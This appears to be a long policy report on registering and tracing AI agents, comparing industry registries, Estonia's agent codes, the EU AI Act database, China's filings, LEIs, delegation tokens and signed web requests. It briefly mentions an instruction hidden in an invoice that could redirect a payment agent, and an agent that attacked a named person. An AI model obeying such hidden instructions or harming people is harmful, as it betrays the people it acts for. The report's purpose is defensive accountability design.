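Companies had four weeks to correct their entries before publication, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index is more reliable than the blockchain registry because people checked each entry. Checking thousands of products this way would be hard, let alone keeping the entries current.

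### Comparing the records

The table compares two working registries, the two research proposals and the index.

| | ANS, as run by GoDaddy | ERC-8004 | Agent card (Chan and colleagues) | Agent ID (Huang and colleagues) | AI Agent Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One version of an agent at one domain | Whatever the token holder registers | Instance, with facts about its underlying system | Instance | Product |
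| Name | Version and domain | Serial number and free-text name | Identifier linked to the card | Unique identifier with its own keys | Product name |
| Responsible party | Owner and publisher | Blockchain address | User, developers, computer supplier | Creator, deployer, owner, controller | Developer's legal entity and parent company |
| Base model | None listed | No field | Listed as a dependency | Hash of the model; origin optional | Model name, where public |
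| Version | Part of the name | Protocol version only | None listed | Included, with a hash | Release and update dates |
| Tools | Yes | Through linked cards and servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permissions | Those the agent needs | No field | Yes | Permitted tools and tasks | Actions that need approval |
| Safety tests | None listed | Separate registry, not live by May 2026 | Evaluations and incidents | Signed compliance claims | Internal and outside tests, incidents |
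| Status | Active, deprecated or revoked | Active or not | Planned lifetime | Active, suspended, revoked or archived | No field |
| Who checks | Registry checks the domain; publisher declares the rest | Blockchain checks control of the token; owner declares the rest | Left open | Organisations that sign credentials | Researchers, from public documents |

The working registries have the most detail on how to reach an agent, because publishers use them to attract customers. A firm that wants customers will readily provide a working address and a list of skills, but it has less to gain from naming the model, since a customer might then go directly to the model's maker. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, one AI developer objected that neither A2A nor ERC-8004 includes the underlying language model in the agent's signature, although changing the model can alter the agent's behaviour considerably.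 *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists the model or software version among the facts that an agent's identity should tie together, along with its operator, permitted tasks and authority to spend money.

A service address is also a poor substitute for an incident contact. It connects a caller to the agent, so a bank that used it to complain about C's payment might reach the same software that made the payment. The blockchain file can include an email address, but neither the address nor a person to read the messages is required. Among the established products in the index, 18 of 30 had a programme through which outsiders could report security flaws, but a bank with a missing payment would need a different contact and a faster response.

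Retirement gets little attention outside ANS and the Agent ID. Concordium's *CIS-8004* (2026) adapts the Ethereum standard for another blockchain and adds a way to revoke an agent's entry. The software library for ERC-8004 marks agents as active by default. If C went out of business, its bookkeeping agent could stay listed as active indefinitely, because the only people able to change the entry would have stopped maintaining it. ANS partly addresses this by using certificates that C would have to renew.

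## What do governments record about AI agents, or plan to record?

Governments, unlike GoDaddy, can make registration compulsory and fine people who don't register. The EU and China already have laws like this, but they cover AI systems and models in general, so an agent is included only if it meets the definition. Estonia wants to be the first country to give official identities to agents themselves, though its scheme would be voluntary.

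### Estonia's agent code

On 17 June 2026 Estonia's Prime Minister, Kristen Michal, backed an advisory board's proposal to create "AI ID codes". The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) says the main reason is that people who want an AI assistant to act for them may have to give it access to all their services and data. With a separate code, an owner could let an agent view data without changing it, prepare a payment, or spend up to a fixed sum. The announcement covered agents acting for individuals, companies and other organisations.

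Ilves, writing in a personal capacity, said that Estonia's plan gives agents no new rights and only extends a system that Estonians already use to act for one another. This was a reply to press coverage such as Bloomberg's, which was headlined "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers".

That system depends on the personal code, an 11-digit number that every resident has. State registries, banks, pharmacies and schools all use it to label their records. It isn't secret, and it appears on invoices and class lists. A thief who knows the number gains nothing without the owner's ID card or phone-based equivalent and the matching PINs. When one person authorises another to do something, the system links their codes and records the scope of the authority and its end date. Ilves counted more than 191 separate permissions that can be granted for tax and customs reporting alone.

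An agent code in the same format could replace the second person's code in such a grant. In August, the working assumption was that agent codes would start with 9 and that a separate register would hold them and link each to its owner.

Tähismaa (2026), in *Ministeerium*, describes the economy ministry's more detailed plan from September:

- Estonian citizens, people with a residence permit or right of residence, and e-residents (foreigners with an Estonian digital ID) could register agents.
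- One person could have several agents for different purposes.
- Each owner would set limits. For example, an agent might pay bills of up to 100 euros, and the owner would have to confirm anything larger.
- Banks and other services could decide whether to accept agents, and on what terms.
- The state's Information System Authority would build the registration system and a way for services to look up whom an agent is acting for.

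The ministry chose three possible uses to prepare first. An agent could summarise ten years of a person's blood tests, file two kinds of tax return, or pay bills from a bank account with limited rights. After trials, the government wants to raise the question of recognition across the EU.

By late October the government had narrowed the plan. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, only individuals will be able to register agents at first, and only one each. The government will see how that works before going further.

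The narrower version would leave out customer E in the bookkeeping example, because E is a company. It may also complicate the tax trial, because the two returns, the VAT return and the declaration of income and social tax, are mostly business filings. Someone with authority to file for the business would presumably have to pass that authority to an agent registered in their own name.

Kotka and Ilves wanted one code to cover all of a person's software, but a bank couldn't use that code to tell the person's tax agent from the agent that pays their bills. If each person's single code covered only one agent, somebody who used both would have to leave one unregistered.

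### Cybernetica's objections

The ministry allowed 12 days for comments on the draft. Practitioners, state agencies and lawyers criticised it, the business newspaper Äripäev reported in *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026). The State Chancellery approved the draft by the deadline, but no ministry or other government body did.

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, said it could be dangerous if adopted as written, and advised ministries not to approve it.

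Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told ERR that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. He said the agent would also need a strong way to prove its identity and sign documents, comparable to the ID card or its phone-based equivalents. Otherwise a user might give broad powers to an agent with weak security, and a criminal who couldn't break the security of the user's ID card could attack the agent instead.

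Economy and Industry Minister Liina Vahtras replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, not give agents identities of their own. That addresses the worry about legal personhood, but not Ansper's concern. Even to tell a person from a machine, a bank has to know that the agent is using its own code. If the agent logs in with its owner's credentials, the bank will see only the owner. And if agent codes are as public as personal codes, a fraudster could quote somebody else's.

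Estonia could address this by issuing a secret key with each agent code, as it already does with ID cards, so it needn't give up on the register. But it would be risky to let agents make payments before the keys exist.

Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on AI agent codes on 12 November. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) describes it as an amendment to the Public Information Act that would let people register a unique code linking them to software that acts for them. The stated aims are to show whether a person or an agent carried out an action, and to make the agent's actions secure, verifiable and attributable to a particular person, according to Äripäev's *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise* (2026). Parliament, the Riigikogu, must still approve the bill before it becomes law.

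The essential fields for tracing are the code and its owner. The owner's limits are at least as valuable, because a 100-euro limit would have stopped the 40,000-euro payment before anyone had to investigate it. But the September plan, as Tähismaa describes it, doesn't mention the agent's product, developer or model. If E could register, the bank could use the code to identify E, which it already knew from the account number, but not C or B.

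Registration is voluntary, so the scheme will also miss operators like MJ Rathbun's. Registration could still become common if banks and tax offices refused to deal with unregistered agents.

### The EU database

The EU's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, starts with the product. Article 71 requires the European Commission to set up a database of high-risk AI systems, most of which the public can search. High-risk systems are mainly those for use in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as education, hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Article 49 sets out who must register, and Annex VIII lists what they must enter.

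| Who registers | When | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) | Before sale or first use | Provider's name, address and contact details; the system's trade name and any other reference that helps to trace it; purpose; inputs and operating logic; status; countries where it is available; certificates, declaration of conformity and instructions |
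| Provider that considers its system exempt, although it is for use in a listed area | Before sale or first use | Provider's contact details; trade name and reference; purpose; the grounds for the exemption; status; countries |
| Public body that uses a high-risk system | Before use | The body's contact details; a link to the provider's entry; summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and, where one is required, on data protection |

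There are exceptions for sensitive uses. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see, and providers of systems that help run critical infrastructure register them at the national level.

C would not have to register its bookkeeping agent, because paying invoices isn't on the list of sensitive areas. If C adapted the product to rank job applicants, it would have to register it as a high-risk system or risk a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover. A city council that used that version would need its own entry, linked to C's, but E would not, because E is a private company. So the database could help people find the public bodies that use a faulty product, but not most of its other users.

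General-purpose agents are harder to fit into this scheme, because the law classifies a system largely by the purpose its provider intends. A user can ask a browser agent to rank job applicants, even though its provider may never have intended that use. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including registration. An employer who does this by typing one instruction into a browser agent is unlikely to realise it.

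The database includes a working contact for the provider, which most of the industry registries lack. But Annex VIII doesn't list a company registration number, which makes it harder to be sure which legal entity a name refers to. It also has no separate field for the base model or the version. A provider could put a version number in the tracing reference, but no field would clearly show that C had switched to B's next model.

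The rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments have since postponed them to 2 December 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay and an end to registration for systems that providers consider exempt. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to the new date but kept that registration duty.

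Keeping the registration requirement for systems that claim the exemption was probably the right decision for tracing. Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, for example because their system only does a narrow procedural task, and many agent developers could describe their products that way. Without an entry, a regulator would have no easy way to find these products and check the claim.

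### China's filings

China's filing requirements began with recommendation algorithms. Since March 2022, companies using ones that could shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. They give the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a description for the public. They must display the filing number on their website or app, report changes within ten working days, and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service. These deadlines are a sensible way to prevent abandoned entries, except when the company no longer exists.

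In August 2023 China extended the filing duty to publicly available generative AI services with similar influence. These services also need a security assessment. The regulator publishes a list of each model's name, the organisation that filed it, its region, the filing number and the date. By the end of 2024 the list had 302 services.

Companies that build an app on somebody else's filed model go through a simpler local registration, and 105 apps were registered this way in 2024. The app must show its users the name and number of the filed model it runs on. Neither Estonia's plan nor the EU database has an equivalent. In a recall, the regulator could look for apps that display the faulty model's number.

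However, the link covers only one step of the supply chain. If C's product called B's model directly, C would have to name B's model. But the public list has no column for the model that B fine-tuned to make its own, so the public couldn't follow the chain to A. Similarly, an entry for Composer 2 wouldn't lead to Kimi K2.5.

C might not have to file. The generative AI rules apply to services for the public, not to a company that uses a model only for its own work. The filing system is also mainly meant for services that can affect public opinion, and a bookkeeping tool for wholesalers has little to do with that.

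Another Chinese rule comes closer to tracing individual actions. Since September 2025, AI services have had to put a label in the metadata of the files they generate, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. An investigator could use the label to trace a fake invoice to the service that produced it, provided nobody had stripped the metadata. But the rule doesn't cover payment orders, logins or database changes, because they aren't generated files of this kind.

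### Which fields would lead to a running agent?

| | Estonia's agent code | EU database | China's generative AI filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives the entry | A person's agent | A product | A model, or an app built on one |
| Who registers | The owner, voluntarily | The provider, and public bodies that use the product | The provider |
| Principal | Yes | No | No |
| Developer | Not in the September plan | Yes | Yes |
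| Base model | Not in the September plan | No separate field | Yes, for apps that call a filed model directly |
| Limits on what the agent may do | Set by the owner | Intended purpose only | No |
| Identifier for each running copy | No | No | No |
| Would a bank see it during a payment? | Yes, if the agent uses its code | No | No |

Only the Estonian code would appear in an agent's online actions, so only it could link a live action to an entry. It would identify the owner rather than the running copy. The EU and Chinese fields describe a product or a model, so they are useful once an investigator knows which one to look up. The bank doesn't know this when the money disappears. C's agent could include its EU reference or Chinese filing number with each payment order, but neither register requires that.

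The records would be more useful together. The Estonian code would show that E's agent sent the order, an EU-style entry would give a contact at C, and a Chinese-style entry would name B's model. The records lack a field that connects the person's code to the product, and an identifier for the copy that paid. Estonia could add the field by asking owners which product they use, although many would forget to update their answer when they switched. Having the agent send its product identifier along with its owner's code would be more reliable. The operator would still have to supply the identifier for the copy.

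### The United States

The United States has focused on technical standards for agent identity rather than a national register. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. NIST asked companies what information an agent's identity needs to contain, and whether that information should stay fixed or change with each task. It also asked how to prove that an agent is authorised to take a particular action, and how to keep logs that link the action to a person.

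These questions cover much of what the three registers leave out, including the identity of a running copy. But the paper is mainly about agents that work inside an organisation, where one employer controls the accounts, the network and the logs. That employer can refuse to run any agent without an identifier, but E's bank has no such power over C and can only refuse the payment.

In August 2026 the intelligence official Doug Cossa also called for agents to have digital IDs. Intelligence agencies could introduce these on their own networks without waiting for a national register, but the IDs would help outsiders only if other organisations could recognise them and find out who issued them.

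## How can a record show who built, controls and answers for an agent?

Many registries have a field for an agent's owner, but they use the word differently. GoDaddy's registry would list C as the owner of the bookkeeping agent, because C controls the domain. Estonia's register, if it accepted companies, would list E, because the agent acts for E. On Ethereum, the owner is whoever holds a token. Even if all three entries were correct, the bank might still not know whom to call about the 40,000 euros.

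A record can avoid this by recording three chains separately. The development chain shows who made the agent, from the base model to the finished product. The control chain shows which organisation runs the agent and who owns that organisation. The authority chain shows who allowed the agent to act, and within what limits. In the bookkeeping example, suppose a holding company, H, owns C, and E's finance director gave the agent access to the bank account.

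| Chain | Links in the example | What the bank could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A's base model → B's fine-tuned model → C's product → sub-agent four | Warn other companies that use the same model or product |
| Control | H → C → sub-agent four, on D's machines | Get the sub-agent stopped, ask for its logs, find a company to sue |
| Authority | E → E's finance director → first agent → sub-agent four → payment order | Check whether anybody allowed this payment |

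C appears in both the development and control chains because it built the product and runs it. If E had installed the product on its own account at D, the control chain would lead to E, but the development chain would stay the same. If H sold C, only the control chain would change. If the record had a single "owner" field, someone would have to decide which of these changes counted as a change of owner.

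The development chain depends on each developer naming the model it started from, which Cursor did not do in its launch announcement. A worldwide numbering system already exists for the control chain.

### The Legal Entity Identifier

Names are a poor way to identify companies. Italy's central credit register used to identify foreign borrowers by name and country, so it could list one company as two borrowers, "ABC S.A." and "ABC Société anonyme", each with part of the debt. This example comes from the *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators.

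The 2008 financial crisis exposed the same problem on a much larger scale, because regulators could not quickly and accurately identify the parties to financial transactions across borders. The G20 countries backed a common identifier in 2011 and endorsed the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) plan for it in 2012. In 2014 the FSB set up the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) to run the system.

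A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) has 20 letters and digits. The first four show which issuer assigned the code, and the last two are check digits. To test a code, a computer replaces each letter with a number (A becomes 10, B becomes 11, and so on) and divides the resulting number by 97. The remainder should be 1. Most typing mistakes change the remainder, so a bank can catch them without looking up the code. The check digits don't stop a fraudster who copies C's code correctly.

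Each code leads to a free public record. Level 1 data covers "who is who", including the organisation's official name and registered address, and Level 2 data covers "who owns whom". An organisation applies for its own code, and the issuer checks the details against a company register or legal documents. The organisation has to confirm the details every year and usually pay a fee. In 2019 organisations in almost every country the FSB reviewed could get a code for $65 or less and renew it for $50 or less.

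The LEI system had 3,106,013 active codes at the end of June 2026, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026). That count includes codes whose owners have missed the annual renewal. Only 1,926,977 (62%) were up to date, and about 1.18 million had lapsed.

Public sources fully supported the Level 1 data for 88% of all codes, so the name and address were probably right when the issuer last checked. But if C had let its code lapse and then moved, the bank might write to C's old address. The issuer generally can't correct the record without C's agreement. If C had also changed its name, it might get a second code.

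### "No LEI, no trade"

Few organisations get an LEI unless somebody requires it. The best-known requirement is European and nicknamed "no LEI, no trade". Under MiFID II, an EU law on financial markets, investment firms must identify corporate clients by LEI when they report trades to regulators. A company could not make those trades without an LEI. The requirements for stock exchanges began on 3 January 2018, according to their European federation, FESE (2018).

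The FSB found that the number of LEIs rose markedly with MiFID II and an earlier EU rule on derivatives. Far fewer organisations registered where countries left registration voluntary. Demand has continued to grow. The FSB's *Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2024) counted 2.6 million active LEIs, 84% more than in 2019, but still listed cost and a lack of perceived incentives among the obstacles to using them in cross-border payments.

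The European rule probably worked because investment firms could turn away clients who had no code. Banks could similarly refuse payment orders from agents whose operators have not identified themselves.

The rule was less effective at keeping details current, because investment firms don't have to make sure their clients renew. Companies that report their own derivatives trades in the EU do have to renew, and in 2019 fewer than 1% of the codes in those reports had lapsed. Free renewal doesn't seem to be enough. Chinese organisations paid nothing for their codes in 2019, yet renewed only 57% of those that were due. By mid-2026, the non-renewal rate in China was 97.8%, according to GLEIF. To keep contact details working, a registry of agents would therefore have to require renewal as well as registration.

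Coverage is also patchy. In 2019 between 2% and 7% of eligible organisations in Canada, the EU and the United States had an LEI. The parent companies of large banks had one, but many of their subsidiaries did not. C might have an LEI if it had issued bonds, but E, a small wholesaler, probably wouldn't. So an agent registry should also accept numbers from national company registers, as long as it records which register each number came from.

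### Parents and beneficial owners

LEI records contain much less about who owns C. Each organisation has to report its direct and ultimate parents, but "parent" here means only a company that includes the organisation's finances in its own group accounts. If H's accounts include C's income and debts, C should report H.

Most organisations report no parent at all:

| What the organisation reports about its direct parent | Share | What the bank would learn |
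|---|---|---|
| No parent under the accounting definition | 89% | The reason, but no name |
| A parent with an LEI | 4% | The parent's code, and so its name and address |
| A parent without an LEI | 4% | That a parent exists |
| Information that is not public | 3% | That the organisation is withholding it |

GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* lists the permitted exceptions. An organisation can report no parent if a person controls it directly, if the entity that controls it doesn't prepare group accounts, or if nobody is known to control it, as in a company with many small shareholders. It can also report that its parent has no LEI. The LEI system once gathered some details about such parents for internal use, but its overseers ended this after a pilot, according to A-Team Insight.

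The last exception, "non-public", replaced five others in 2022. It covers legal bans on disclosure, contractual restrictions, actual or possible harm from disclosure, and a parent organisation's refusal to consent. An organisation can get and renew a code without revealing a relationship that the exception covers.

An accounting parent is also different from a beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. Suppose one woman owns all of H. She is the beneficial owner of C, but C's record would list H as the ultimate parent. H's record would show that a person controls it, without naming her. If she sold H to another person, neither record would have to change.

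British and American authorities told the FSB that they would find data on control more useful than data on accounting relationships. The Americans pointed out that the existing data omits joint ventures and companies that share directors. In 2019 the FSB recommended considering adding beneficial ownership and other relationships.

These gaps may not matter much in the case of the wrong payment, because C can stop the sub-agent and hand over its logs no matter who owns C. They matter more if C doesn't respond or has no money, or if the same person runs ten companies whose agents all make similar apparent mistakes.

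### The verifiable LEI

Because C's code is public, anyone could enter it in an agent's record. The verifiable LEI (vLEI), a signed digital credential, is meant to prevent this by letting an organisation prove that the code refers to it. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (September 2026) proposes extending the vLEI to agents.

GLEIF is promoting its own system here. It receives part of each LEI fee, and it wrote the paper with people from companies whose products the paper features. But the paper is fairly open about what the proposal still lacks.

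If E used the system, it would give its agent authority in five steps:

1. E gets an LEI, and an accredited issuer gives it a vLEI.
2. E's finance director gets a credential that links her to E and states her role.
3. She signs a mandate for the agent. The agent has its own identifier, created under hers, so a bank can trace it back to her.
4. The mandate sets the scope. For example, the agent may pay approved suppliers up to 10,000 euros at a time.
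5. The mandate has an end date, say 31 March.

The agent would send these credentials to the bank with each payment order. The bank would confirm who issued them, check that nobody had revoked them, and compare the order with the mandate. It would have refused to pay 40,000 euros. The agent would also never need the director's banking password.

The credentials for organisations and their staff already exist. GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* mentions six new vLEI issuers, and Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* describes a trial for companies in which monetary authorities from five countries took part. The mandate for agents is still a proposal, with no agreed format and no standard way for banks to check one.

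GLEIF describes a prototype called Agent-Anchor, which connected agents to the vLEI and let customers check during a call or chat which company an agent came from. *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026) proposes adding both identifiers to an agent protocol, but it is one person's draft.

A signed limit also isn't enough if nobody tracks how much the agent has spent. A fraudster who knew the 10,000-euro limit could request four payments of 10,000 euros, and each one would comply with the mandate. GLEIF therefore distinguishes between the mandate's fixed terms and its current state, such as the amount already spent. Somebody has to check the current state before every payment.

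That could be the bank, the payment network or the company itself, among others. GLEIF says that doing it in-house isn't practical for small and medium-sized companies, such as E, and that most banks can't yet do it economically for them either.

### Is the authority chain enough?

GLEIF argues that, at least for now, controlling what agents may do is more useful than identifying the agents themselves. An agent combines models, tools and data that keep changing, so the industry could take a long time to agree on what an agent's identity consists of. Until then, it could be enough for a bank to know who gave the agent its authority, for how long and with what limits. Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, similarly argues that the law on responsibility is sound but that a fast way to prove which organisation is behind an agent is missing.

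This is a good argument about whether the bank should make a payment, but it is much less convincing once a payment has gone wrong. The mandate would lead the bank to E's finance director, who probably doesn't know which model C was using. Other companies with the same faulty model wouldn't get a warning.

GLEIF says more work is needed on how to show that a running agent is still set up the way it was when somebody authorised it. It would prefer the organisation using the agent to vouch for this. That makes sense for a large company running its own agents, which is the main case GLEIF has in mind. But E can't see inside C's product, so C or D would have to vouch for it instead.

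The chain also wouldn't settle who pays. In the GLEIF paper, Thomas Hardjono of MIT counts five parties to a typical agent payment: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud provider, the payment company and the bank. Each has separate obligations, which Hardjono says are unclear by default when software starts the payment.

### Delegation through an ordinary login

E could also record the authority without an LEI. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, a related standard that lets people log in to one service with an account from another. Hardjono also co-wrote this paper.

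E's finance director would log in to an identity provider and register the agent there, or C's product could register it automatically. The bank would then be able to check three tokens:

- The user's ID token represents the director. It is the same kind of token that websites already use for logins.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent. It could contain just an identifier, or also the agent's abilities, limitations and relationships to other AI systems.
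- The delegation token contains the director's permission. She signs it, and it includes a hash of each of the other two tokens or some other reference to them, so that nobody can quietly attach her permission to a different agent.

The delegation token should also show when the permission expires or where to check whether the person who granted it has cancelled it. It can include the agent's goal, its limits and an address for reporting what the agent does. Estonia's system, as Ilves describes it, records much the same facts when one person acts for another.

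Ordinary software must be able to enforce the limits. If the director just tells the agent in plain English to pay only genuine invoices, the model might follow a contrary instruction hidden in an invoice. South and colleagues therefore recommend basing the limits on resources, such as particular accounts, files and tools. If the bank allows payments only to a fixed list of accounts, the hidden instruction can't add another account.

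Most people won't want to write such rules themselves. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate a plain request into precise permissions for the user to check. They also warn about "prompt fatigue", in which people see so many approval requests that they stop reading them. For example, a finance director who has to approve every invoice may soon approve a fraudulent one without noticing.

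### Passing authority to a sub-agent

The three tokens cover a grant from a person to an agent, but the bookkeeping agent's five copies each need some authority too. If the first agent gave them its own token, each copy could do everything the first agent could, and the bank couldn't tell which one had made a payment.

It would be safer for the first agent to issue a smaller grant to each copy:

| | E's grant to the first agent | The first agent's grant to sub-agent four |
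|---|---|---|
| Who may receive money | All approved suppliers | The 12 suppliers in its batch |
| Limit per payment | 10,000 euros | 10,000 euros |
| Total limit | 100,000 euros | 18,000 euros |
| Expiry | 31 March | One hour after it starts |
| Further delegation | To copies of itself only | None |

The bank could then require that no entry in the right-hand column be broader than the one to its left. It wouldn't have to trust the first agent's judgement, because it could reject a grant that broke that rule.

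But five grants can each obey the rule and still add up to more than E's original limit of 100,000 euros. If every copy had a total limit of 30,000, together they could spend 150,000. The bank would have to count all their payments against the original limit.

GLEIF hasn't decided how its mandates should handle sub-agents. A mandate could let an agent delegate further, or every agent could need a separately issued credential. If the finance director had to sign a credential for each copy, she would sign 60 a year for this one product, probably without reading most of them. It seems better to let the agent delegate within limits she sets once.

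Cancelling authority is harder than narrowing it. If the director cancels the first agent's grant, the grants to its copies should stop working too, but that only happens if the bank checks every link up to E. GLEIF estimates that a bank with recent copies of the necessary information could verify a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond. Fetching everything afresh would take several seconds.

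Hardjono's examples of low-risk purchases for agents, such as taxi rides and groceries, come to about 28 million transactions a day in the United States. Checking them all would take less than a day of one server's time with stored information, but thousands of server-days with fresh information. Services will therefore want to store information, so an agent may be able to keep spending for a while after somebody cancels its authority. A bank could reasonably accept older information for a bag of groceries but wait a few seconds for fresh information before sending 40,000 euros.

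### Where the chains break

A shell company, one with no real business, could pass most of these checks. A fraudster could register a company, get an LEI for it and sign a valid mandate for an agent. The company's name and address would be accurate, but its record might show only that an unnamed person controls it. The bank would be left with an empty account and the address of a company registration firm.

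The record may not be current. Belize and Seychelles, popular places to set up offshore companies, have two of the five highest rates of non-renewal, at 80% and 69%. A registry could ask for the beneficial owner's name and keep it private, but a fraudster might pay someone to pose as the owner. For agents that move large sums, the bank would also want to know whether the operator had the money or insurance to cover a loss.

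Individuals are another gap, because LEIs are for organisations and only some sole traders can get one. The person behind MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, might not have been able to get one. South and colleagues would let people link an agent to anything from an email account to a stronger form of digital identity, but an email account might not reveal a real name. Instead, a company that had verified the operator's identity could give the registry a reference number, forward complaints without revealing the operator's name, and disclose the name if a court ordered it to.

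In GLEIF's design, the agent's identifier sits under that of the person who authorised it, so if E's finance director resigned and E cancelled her credential, the agent should lose its authority too. This is sensible because nobody still at E would have approved the agent's limits. But E would need her successor to sign a new mandate before the next invoices were due. The registry should keep the old mandate, because a supplier may complain in April about a payment made in March.

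The hardest case may be a sub-agent that belongs to somebody else. Suppose C's agent hires an invoice-checking agent from another company, F. F has its own owners and may use a different model, so the development and control chains each gain a new branch. E has no contract with F and may never have heard of it.

If C's agent lent its own token to F's agent, the bank would think it was dealing with C. It would ask C for logs that only F had, or ask C to stop software that only F could stop. F's agent therefore needs its own record and a separate grant that names C's agent as the source. E's original grant should also specify whether C's agent may hire outsiders. GLEIF says that agents working together across companies may need shared or compatible logs, but its proposed trial of supplier payments excludes chains of several agents. Until companies have a standard way to handle such chains,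 C's agent could let F's agent check the invoices but send the payments itself.

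## How can a service check that an agent matches its record?

Even if the record for C's bookkeeping agent is complete and correct, anyone could copy the agent's identifier. The bank therefore has to check that the software sending it a payment order is the software described in the record.

Four kinds of evidence can help:

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The sender has a particular secret key | Which software used the key, and on whose instructions |
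| Hash | Two files are identical | Whether the agent is running that file |
| Attestation | A machine loaded particular software | What the software read and did afterwards |
| Auditor's statement | Somebody checked the agent on a certain date | How good the check was, and whether the agent has changed since |

These methods work best together. An auditor could test version 2.3.0 of the agent and sign a statement that includes the hash of its model file. A machine at D could attest that it has loaded a file with the same hash, and the agent could sign its orders with a key that never leaves that machine. The bank could then connect an order to the model the auditor tested. If C switched to another model, the hashes would no longer match, and the bank would know that the statement was out of date.

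### A signed web request

Websites have long recognised bots by their network address or by the name a program gives itself. But any program can give a false name, and network addresses are no more reliable for websites than they are for investigators. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that bots sign their requests instead. If C's agent wanted to download an invoice from a supplier's website, it would work like this:

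1. **Key publication.** C creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. **Signature.** The agent signs its request with the private key. The signature covers at least the supplier's domain and the web address that leads to C's key file, and it includes a creation time and an expiry time.
3. **Lookup.** The supplier's site fetches the key file from C's domain and checks the signature. It can store the file for later requests.
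4. **Decision.** The site now has a name for the sender that it can verify. It can log the request, limit how many more it accepts, or block C altogether.

Meunier and Major require sites to look up each stored key together with the address it came from. Otherwise, a fraudster could publish a key on his own domain, wait for the supplier's site to store it, and then send a request that gives C's address but is signed with his own key. If the site searched its stored keys by key number alone, it would accept the signature and attribute the request to C. C could not detect this, because the site would never contact C's domain.

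The minimum signature doesn't cover the page or the content of the request, so anyone who obtained a signed request could reuse its signature for a different request to the same site until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026).

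A bank should ask for more than the minimum, because a signature on a payment order that didn't cover the amount and the account number wouldn't prove that C's agent had asked to send 40,000 euros. Agents can cover the content by signing a hash of it, but this is optional, since most automated requests only fetch a page.

A service also couldn't tell the six copies of C's agent apart if they shared a key, unless C put each copy's identifier in the request and had the signature cover it. C would then find it hard to deny which identifier it had used.

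### Who signs their requests?

The protocol is still a draft. The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group called for a specification to be ready for final review by April 2026, but the group did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft until 1 September. By then, companies had been using earlier versions for more than a year.

Adoption is easier to describe than to measure. Rijo lists several companies that sign or check requests:

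- Cloudflare checks signatures across its network. Operators who want it to treat their bots as verified have to register their key files.
- OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests.
- Google signs only some of the requests from its agent and calls this experimental. It advises websites to keep using network addresses as their main check.
- Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, signs browser traffic with a key that belongs to the service. Keys for individual customers are planned.

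Rijo also puts machines' share of web requests at 57.4%, but that figure counts all automated traffic, signed or unsigned. A list of large companies doesn't show what share of agents sign their requests, and small operators may be much less likely to sign theirs.

Amazon's approach would be a problem for tracing. If C ran its agent on Amazon's platform, the supplier could confirm that the request came from the platform, but not that it came from C. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* points out that many agents use remote browsers supplied by another company but act for individual users rather than for that company. A registry would therefore need to record whose key an agent uses as well as the key's address.

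The charter also excludes interfaces built for software, which C's agent would probably use to send payment orders. It covers websites meant for people. Even so, Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard built systems for agent purchases on the same foundation in October 2025.

The protocol also doesn't show whether E authorised a request, because it doesn't deal with users or delegation. Flanagan mentions a separate session on delegation and traceability at the IETF's November meeting.

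### What does a hash of the model show?

C's key could stay the same while the model behind it changed. A hash of the weights, like the one in the Agent ID that Huang and colleagues proposed, would reveal even a tiny change.

Imagine a model with only one weight, stored as a text file that contains the digit 7. SHA-256, a common way of computing hashes, gives these results:

| Version | Content of the file | Start of the hash |
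|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 7902699b |
| After one step of fine-tuning, which raises the weight by 1 | 8 | 2c624232 |
| After compression, which rounds the weight to the nearest multiple of 5 | 5 | ef2d127d |

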